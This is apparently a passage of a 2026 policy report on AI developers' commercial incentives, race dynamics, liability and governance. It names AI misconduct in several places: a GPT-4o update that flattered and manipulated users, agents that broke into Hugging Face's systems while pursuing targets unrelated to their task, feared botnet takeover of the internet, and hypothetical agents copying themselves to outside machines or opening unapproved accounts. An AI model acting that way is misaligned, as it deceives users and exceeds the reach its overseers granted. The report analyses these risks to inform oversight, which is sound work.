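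Available usage figures fit the formula. The Next Web reported that active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, while requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold. If the second figure counts all such requests, the average user made about twice as many of them. OpenAI found that median use among its own researchers, measured in tokens produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. It was 32 times higher in customer support and 13 times higher in the legal department. A law firm's bill would rise thirteenfold if its usage grew as much as the legal department's and prices stayed constant.

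OpenAI's employees don't pay for their tokens, so their usage probably overstates what customers would buy. All of these figures also come from OpenAI, which profits when other companies follow its example. Hiner, in *New OpenAI data shows dramatic shift to agents*, also points out that agents use more tokens than ChatGPT does, which helps the company's bottom line.

In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people typically decided what to do and left Claude to decide how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. Over seven months, usage shifted from debugging towards tasks that Claude carried out from start to finish. In a separate study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, people delegated consequential tasks in more than half, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift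 in How Humans Work With AI* (2026).

This is good evidence that customers are handing over longer and more important work. It doesn't show how much of the extra revenue comes from wider permissions and how much from models that are better at the work. The two are hard to separate because people tend to give more access to a model that makes fewer mistakes.

### Consumer products and the GPT-4o update

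ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, not by the token, so a longer conversation costs OpenAI money. OpenAI earns more when they renew. Since it began testing advertisements in early 2026, it has also had a reason to want more of people's time. Subscription and advertising revenue both depend on whether people enjoy the product and return to it. This kind of reach is influence over people, which a developer can increase through training without anyone granting the system a permission.

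OpenAI described one such case in unusual detail. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

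OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

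OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the users' approval, and it went with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier explanation in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users' ratings are not revenue, and OpenAI did not say that money influenced the decision. But a company that wanted people to return would watch measures like ratings and usage, and OpenAI gave them more weight than the testers' warning.

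OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' responses looked good. It did not promise to stop training on users' ratings, which it still described as often useful. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent.

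The commercial incentive remained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, many users objected, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. This was not the version it had withdrawn in April, and people preferred it for various reasons. Still, some customers were attached enough to the model's manner to change OpenAI's plans.

### Automating AI research

Developers also extend their agents' reach by using them to build their next models. The developer is then both seller and customer, so no outside buyer sets the agents' permissions. The agents also work close to the company's code and machines.

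In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. OpenAI has a similar aim. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company had made an automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. The aim is commercially appealing because skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that needs fewer of them for each improvement can offer better models sooner. Anthropic has described a future in which firms of 100 people do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

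In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure for how far it had got. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed regular public reporting on how much of its research AI performs. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the method. Anthropic examined internal work records, including messages on Slack, and rated the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI:

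- At AL0, AI has no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, the level that Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works with no person involved.

More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint gives the AL4 share as less than 1 per cent in February, while The Indian Express gives it as 1 per cent in March, but the rise is steep on either account.

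The 26 per cent figure is a share of work, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people still do the parts that determine progress. The figure also depends on what employees happened to write down and on how Anthropic sorted borderline tasks between levels. Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It published the figure less than six weeks before making its prospectus public, when it had reasons to appear both advanced and candid.

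The independent evaluator METR studied the speed of research directly, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup, mostly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. This is better evidence than a company's own figures, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

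OpenAI measures whether agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The intern still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

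OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that by October its agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those involving writing code to serve models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Researchers credited people with all the central ideas in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex.

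In a survey in the November report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. People answer hypothetical questions loosely, but research teams compete for both computing power and staff, so such large shares suggest that the agents are valuable to a developer.

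According to OpenAI's September report, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments on 7 August after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. This supports the earlier point that idle machines can do other work, so a developer can restrict one model without wasting most of the capacity this frees. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

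Both companies are pursuing this goal while saying that they cannot yet reach it safely. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the same weekend for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic told investors it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". The company warned that development could then outpace its safety measures, and admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly. This admission is troubling because a company cannot act on a limit in time if it notices too late that it has passed it.

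### Whether safety sells

Developers also have a commercial reason to be cautious. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has argued that the market will reward safe AI. This is plausible for ordinary mistakes. If the purchasing agent in the example above orders the wrong part every week, the manufacturer will bring back the approvals or switch to another developer's agent. Bringing back the approvals would cut the developer's revenue from $48 a day to $8. Infobae reported that OpenAI's own researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at scale. An agent that needed less review would be worth more to them.

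But a reliable agent earns more largely because customers feel able to let it work unsupervised. Once the manufacturer stops seeing wrong orders, it drops the approvals and raises the card's limit. So the market rewards developers for making agents trustworthy, but because the reward comes as more granted reach, it gives them little reason to limit total reach.

There is little direct evidence that buyers choose the safer developer, and one recent comparison points the other way. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic, which has made safety central to its reputation, still struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, mainly because customers found its models less good in practice. Anthropic should have gained if buyers put safety first. One quarter proves little, especially as large customers can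 be slow to change supplier and Anthropic also had problems with its data-retention terms, but it suggests that a safety reputation cannot make up for a weaker product.

The commercial argument is weakest for rare, severe failures. Suppose that without approvals one order in 100,000 goes disastrously wrong and costs the manufacturer $2 million, and that an employee checking each step would have caught it. The average loss is $20 an order, more than the $12.33 saved by dropping the approvals, so the manufacturer ought to keep them. But at 16 orders a day and 250 working days a year, it places 4,000 orders a year and would wait 25 years, on average, for its first disaster. Until then, the approvals would look like a waste of money from its own experience.

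The developer is in a better position to notice, because the same fault would cause about 400 disasters a year across ten thousand such customers. People would talk about that many failures. Reputation can therefore deter failures that are rare for each customer but common across the market, provided that someone collects the reports and customers learn of them. It is a much weaker deterrent against a fault that appears once in 100 million orders. Such a fault would take two and a half years, on average, to appear among all ten thousand customers, and the developer could have sold many agents by then. If the damage fell on people who had never bought the agent, its customers would have little reason to pay more for a safer one.

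## Who pays when a system overreaches, and what competition adds

People harmed by an agent they never bought can't respond as a customer could, by no longer paying for it. If a developer's agent copies itself onto a hospital's servers or empties strangers' bank accounts, the victims bear the loss, and the developer pays only what a court later orders, if it still can. So even a developer that has estimated the risk correctly can have a financial reason to spend too little on preventing rare disasters.

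### A safeguard that shareholders would decline

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion on a system that detects and shuts down agents that copy themselves to outside machines, and that this would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The safeguard would be worth 0.1 per cent of $10 trillion to society, or $10 billion, which is twice its cost. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested, however large the damage, because victims generally cannot pursue them for the company's debts. Since their stake is $1 trillion, the safeguard would be worth only $1 billion to them, a fifth of its cost, so they would decline it.

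Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and the standard remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. The calculation includes that remedy, since the disaster costs the company everything it has. If victims could recover only a tenth of the company's value, the safeguard would be worth $100 million to shareholders. Even with full liability, the safeguard would be worth its cost to shareholders only if the company were worth at least $5 trillion, more than three times Anthropic's value at its offer price.

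Liability works much better for damage that a company can afford. If the disaster cost $800 billion and the safeguard cut its chance by one percentage point, the safeguard would be worth $8 billion both to society and to a fully liable company, so the company would build it.

Evidence from the oil industry suggests that companies respond to limits on what they can lose. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to carry insurance, which made it harder to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

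The example considers only the finances of a developer's shareholders. The developer's executives and staff would also have to live through the disaster, and some of them chose the company because they worry about such things. Anthropic does devote substantial resources to safety. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that safety monitoring took between 6 and 12 per cent of the company's computing resources, depending on the type of research. It is hard to judge whether that is enough, because nobody can measure a 0.3 per cent chance of something that has never happened. A developer that wants to release a model can therefore settle on the lower estimate of the risk in good faith.

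### The race model

Competition discourages caution, because a developer that stops to build a safeguard may lose its place to one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

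A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing. When *e* is 0, they do not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same level of safety and one considers adding a little more. The extra safety benefits the team only if it wins, which has probability 1/*n*. It also reduces the team's chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and each lost win costs *es*, the difference between winning and watching an equally careful rival win. The team stops adding safety when the gain equals the cost:

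$$\frac{1}{n}=\frac{es}{\mu},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{ne}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to be the one whose care matters. Large differences in skill increase it, because cutting a corner then rarely changes who wins.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2, so the largest possible gap in skill matters twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

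| What the teams know | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 61% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by cutting safety, and stronger teams have to allow for that. When all the teams know everyone's skill, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead permits, so two teams that discover they are almost level will abandon nearly all safety precautions.

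More knowledge can also reduce the risk. If μ is 1, *e* is 0.5 and two teams each know their own skill, telling them each other's skill lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 per cent. Adding teams can reduce the risk too when enmity is low, because the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team with time to spare for safety.

The model makes restrictive assumptions. Teams compete in a single race for one prize, safety has no commercial value, and teams cannot observe their rivals' precautions or make binding agreements with them. In 2026, developers release AI models every few months and share a market, so they can survive losing one round. The race model would fit better if the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement gained a lasting lead. It also fits better if developers only believe this would happen, as Anthropic's prospectus suggests Anthropic does.

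Later models with different assumptions give more varied results. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume that a small lead improves a team's odds without guaranteeing victory. They found that revealing capabilities can make rivals more careful if they learn they are far apart, or make them hurry if they learn they are close. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han and colleagues (2020) modelled developers who copy successful strategies. When developers could win quickly, those who ignored safety won. But private and public interests conflicted only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in some long races society would have gained from more risk-taking.

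These models cannot give the probability of a real disaster, but they show that careful companies may take risks that none of them would choose alone, and that a rule binding everyone can leave all of them better off. In the table's first row, four teams know nobody's skill. A rule requiring full safety would leave each team with the same one-in-four chance of winning but double its expected payoff, from 1/8 to 1/4, because the winner would no longer have an even chance of causing a disaster.

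### What could make a developer pay

Reputational damage is the most immediate penalty, but OpenAI's results since the Hugging Face break-in suggest it is weak. OpenAI reported that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Its total revenue then stayed roughly flat for two months and ended November about 20 per cent below internal expectations. The Wall Street Journal attributed at least part of this to the poor reception of a new model. Customers seem to have reacted more to a disappointing product than to a break-in at another company. A breach that did serious economic damage might well have cost OpenAI more.

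Reputation may matter more in hiring. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that after a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz questions the evidence because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention safety even if it didn't decide their choice.

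Lawsuits have had clearer effects, at least when the developer can afford the damages. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In August of that year, the parents of a teenager sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in their son's death, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and victims of a $10 trillion disaster could collect only a fraction of their losses. Amodei wants existing liability law to keep applying to companies even if they comply with new safety rules. He does not think liability is enough on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

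Insurers could in principle act earlier by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more, but whether they do depends on how much they have at stake. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. An insurer with $300 million at risk would gain $300,000, on average, from the $5 billion safeguard, so it could not offer a discount large enough to change the developer's decision. Several large American insurers were also asking regulators that autumn for permission to exclude AI liabilities from ordinary policies. Texas could make insurance work because the cost of plugging an abandoned well is modest and fairly predictable.

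Some investors own shares across the whole economy, so a disaster would hurt their other holdings. A fund that owns the same fraction of every company bears that fraction of the safeguard's $5 billion cost and receives the same fraction of whatever the safeguard saves companies. The fund should therefore want the safeguard if more than half of the $10 trillion harm would fall on companies rather than on people's health, savings or lives.

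However, share prices give such investors a reason to dislike caution. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. Broadcom's fell 4.8 per cent. A fund that owned the suppliers as well as the developers lost money on the mere prospect of a slowdown. Those prices mostly reflect forecasts of spending on chips, and investors may have no idea how to value a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe. So the falls are better evidence that a slowdown immediately costs shareholders money than that shareholders have weighed the risk of catastrophe and accepted it.

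One developer's accident could also lead governments to restrict all of them. American nuclear utilities recognized this danger after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. That is the most encouraging precedent, but the shared danger does little to make each developer more careful, since much of the damage from its accident would fall on its rivals. It mainly gives companies a reason to watch each other, and AI developers have made little progress on that. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

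### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted a way for leading developers and governments to jointly slow or pause frontier development. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies issued warnings, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could make AI's risks worse. He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through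 a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. In this report's terms, that would be unauthorised reach.

The proposal has three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support, because the law makes certain kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.
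3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, although it had earlier removed a pause commitment from its safety policy. The race model helps explain the order of the steps. A promise to be careful does little good while rivals can't see whether it is kept, and outside evaluators would let them see. But evaluation doesn't make any company slow down, so most of the slowing depends on the second and third steps.

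Several competitors supported the proposal within days. Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk called Amodei "right", according to Financial Express's *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought the details needed work, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The response from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was narrower; he wanted companies to rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure that models are safe.

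Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of these developers, opposed a slowdown. He called the choice between speed and safety a false one and advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He also argued that any company that felt out of control could pause voluntarily. Ghaffary reports that Altman likewise thought companies would pace themselves safely without new rules. Voluntary restraint is possible, but the race model is a reason to expect too little of it, because a company that pauses bears all the losses and shares the benefits with everyone.

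President Trump phoned Huang on stage at a conference on 14 September and called the fears "a hoax". Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, also quotes him as accepting that the country had to act prudently, but without stopping an industry. Trump presented AI as a contest with China that one country would win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, disagree. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, that an American sprint could provoke it to do so, and that both countries could then lose control of their systems.

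Others suspected Amodei's motives. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent scrutiny but opposed letting established developers negotiate limits among themselves. Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks called the campaign a "ninja move" that could serve commercial as well as safety goals, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on frontier progress would help whoever is ahead stay there, but it does not show that the limit would be bad for safety. In the race model, a rule that benefits every team also reduces the risk.

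The investor Gene Munster predicted that developers would not measurably back off, and compared the likely slowdown to a car going from 200 miles an hour to 195. He cited the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

### What has happened since

On 29 September, the White House produced an agreement signed by Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. None of its four layers of controls limits the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"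 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Anthropic has since accepted a real setback by postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI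 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The company is also trying out a limit on recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of all developers at first. The gap is about what the race model would predict for a developer that cannot count on its rivals to follow.

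OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before giving a limited group access. In October its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed that it was holding back a next-generation model for more safety work, but said this involved no major shift of computing power towards safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, but they did not explain who would enforce this.

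Both companies kept releasing frontier models through the autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that they say they want to slow the pace, not stop. Munster's prediction was too pessimistic about Anthropic, which has delayed a model, but it still looks right about the industry because no rule or agreement yet requires a developer to wait.

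A delay may also hurt a developer less than the race model implies. Friar told CNBC on 15 September that slower releases would not hurt OpenAI's business or revenue growth, because the intelligence already available was "massive", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Customers have not exhausted what current models can do, and Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day it disclosed its delay. But OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Both statements can be true if a pause leaves revenue intact for a while but lets rivals catch up.

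OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November does not show whether Friar's claim is right, because the company was still releasing models and customers disliked one of them. Forlini adds that a well-received Google model was taking market share, which suggests that existing models can support growth only while competitors have nothing better to sell. Friar's claim would then be much more likely to hold if every developer slowed down than if OpenAI did so alone.

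## Company structures meant to limit investor pressure

A developer that delays a product when its rivals don't may lose customers to them, so its leaders must be willing to accept that loss and secure enough to keep their jobs afterward. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Shareholders who dislike an expensive delay can vote for directors who will end it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, however, directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit, and a separate body at each company, which exists to protect the mission, chooses most or all of the board.

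### What a public benefit corporation must do

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

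Delaware law does not say how much weight each of these deserves. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision, and choose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $5 billion and was worth $1 billion to shareholders and $10 billion to society. Directors of a public benefit corporation could buy it and explain that they had weighed the public's interest, or decline it and say that the money would do more good elsewhere. A court would probably accept either decision.

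Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. In a listed company, they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds could bring a case. If an AI agent took over a hospital's servers, the hospital could sue for the damage, but it could not sue the directors for neglecting the public. Because only shareholders can enforce the duty, directors are more likely to face complaints that they cared too much about the public than too little.

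Public benefit corporation status matters most when directors want to turn down money. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company already have wide discretion over products, but once they decide to sell control, they must seek the best price. The law professor Stavros Gadinis used Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. He argued that Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what Musk would do with the company.

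Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well they have served their purpose, but the board chooses the standards. Anthropic plans to report annually, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and closes with comments from its trust. Outsiders can check the company against these goals, though a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet. A company can also give up its public benefit status. xAI did so in 2024, as CNBC reported the following year.

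### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic listed with five classes of shares. Only Class A and Class N carry a right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters |
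| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023. At first it could choose one of five directors, and its share grew in stages with time and fundraising, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now choose four of seven. The trust itself cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it elects could if they acted together.

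The trust has five seats, and trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Stubbs's three colleagues in October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with management. A rule against such moves would remove doubt about whether that hope influences a trustee's decisions.

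Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees comes from AI safety research. To judge whether a model might copy itself to outside machines, they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or on advisers. The directors they elect are also more exposed to the share price than the trustees are. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, held 9,410 shares before the offering, and that his charitable fund was interested in buying up to $300 million more. Another director, Chris Liddell, proposed to buy $3 million worth.

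The trust can also weaken its own position by leaving a board seat empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the blogger loops found that only three of the trust's four directors were in place in early October, because one had resigned in May. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a three-to-three tie, so the trust lacked a working majority for some months.

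The founders' single share decides most other votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. After the offering, each founder also had about 1.6 per cent of the total vote through ordinary shares, which, with the special share, gave the seven about 61 per cent together. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, but they would keep the special share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that it expires only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered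 three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which would make it harder to replace the board quickly.

### Who can end the trust

Published accounts disagree about who can end the trust, apparently because Anthropic changed the terms before it listed. In June, Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, described a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who analysed terms that allowed a supermajority of investors to terminate the trust and remove its directors. Fried approved of this because trustees who knew investors could remove them would not push too far.

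The terms at the listing give the power to dissolve the trust mainly to insiders. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must agree to dissolve it. Any one founder can therefore block the dissolution, and outside investors can no longer end the trust on their own.

Roberto Tallarita, another Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and Mowshowitz explains that almost all of these votes are in proportion to the ordinary shares each employee has pledged to charity. Employees are therefore somewhat less likely to join an alliance against the trust for money, because those with the most votes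 have pledged the most wealth. Employees who join a rival lose their Class E shares, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Suppose a new Anthropic model keeps opening accounts that nobody approved. The chief executive wants to release it, but the four directors elected by the trust want to wait. They could outvote the other three and order a delay, and no outside investor could remove them for it. But someone would first have to bring the decision to the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, has seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic bring such decisions to its board. The directors might learn about the accounts only after the release. They could also hear of the problem through the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in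 October were Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust elected both.

The share classes therefore protect Anthropic's management well against a shareholder revolt, but less well against pressure that comes through contracts. According to Rijo's account of the exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. The trust could not change those targets by a vote.

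### Who controls OpenAI

The 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26 per cent of OpenAI's commercial company and the power to appoint and remove every director. On paper, the foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. Unlike the trust, it also has a financial stake, so its charitable budget grows if the company's value does.

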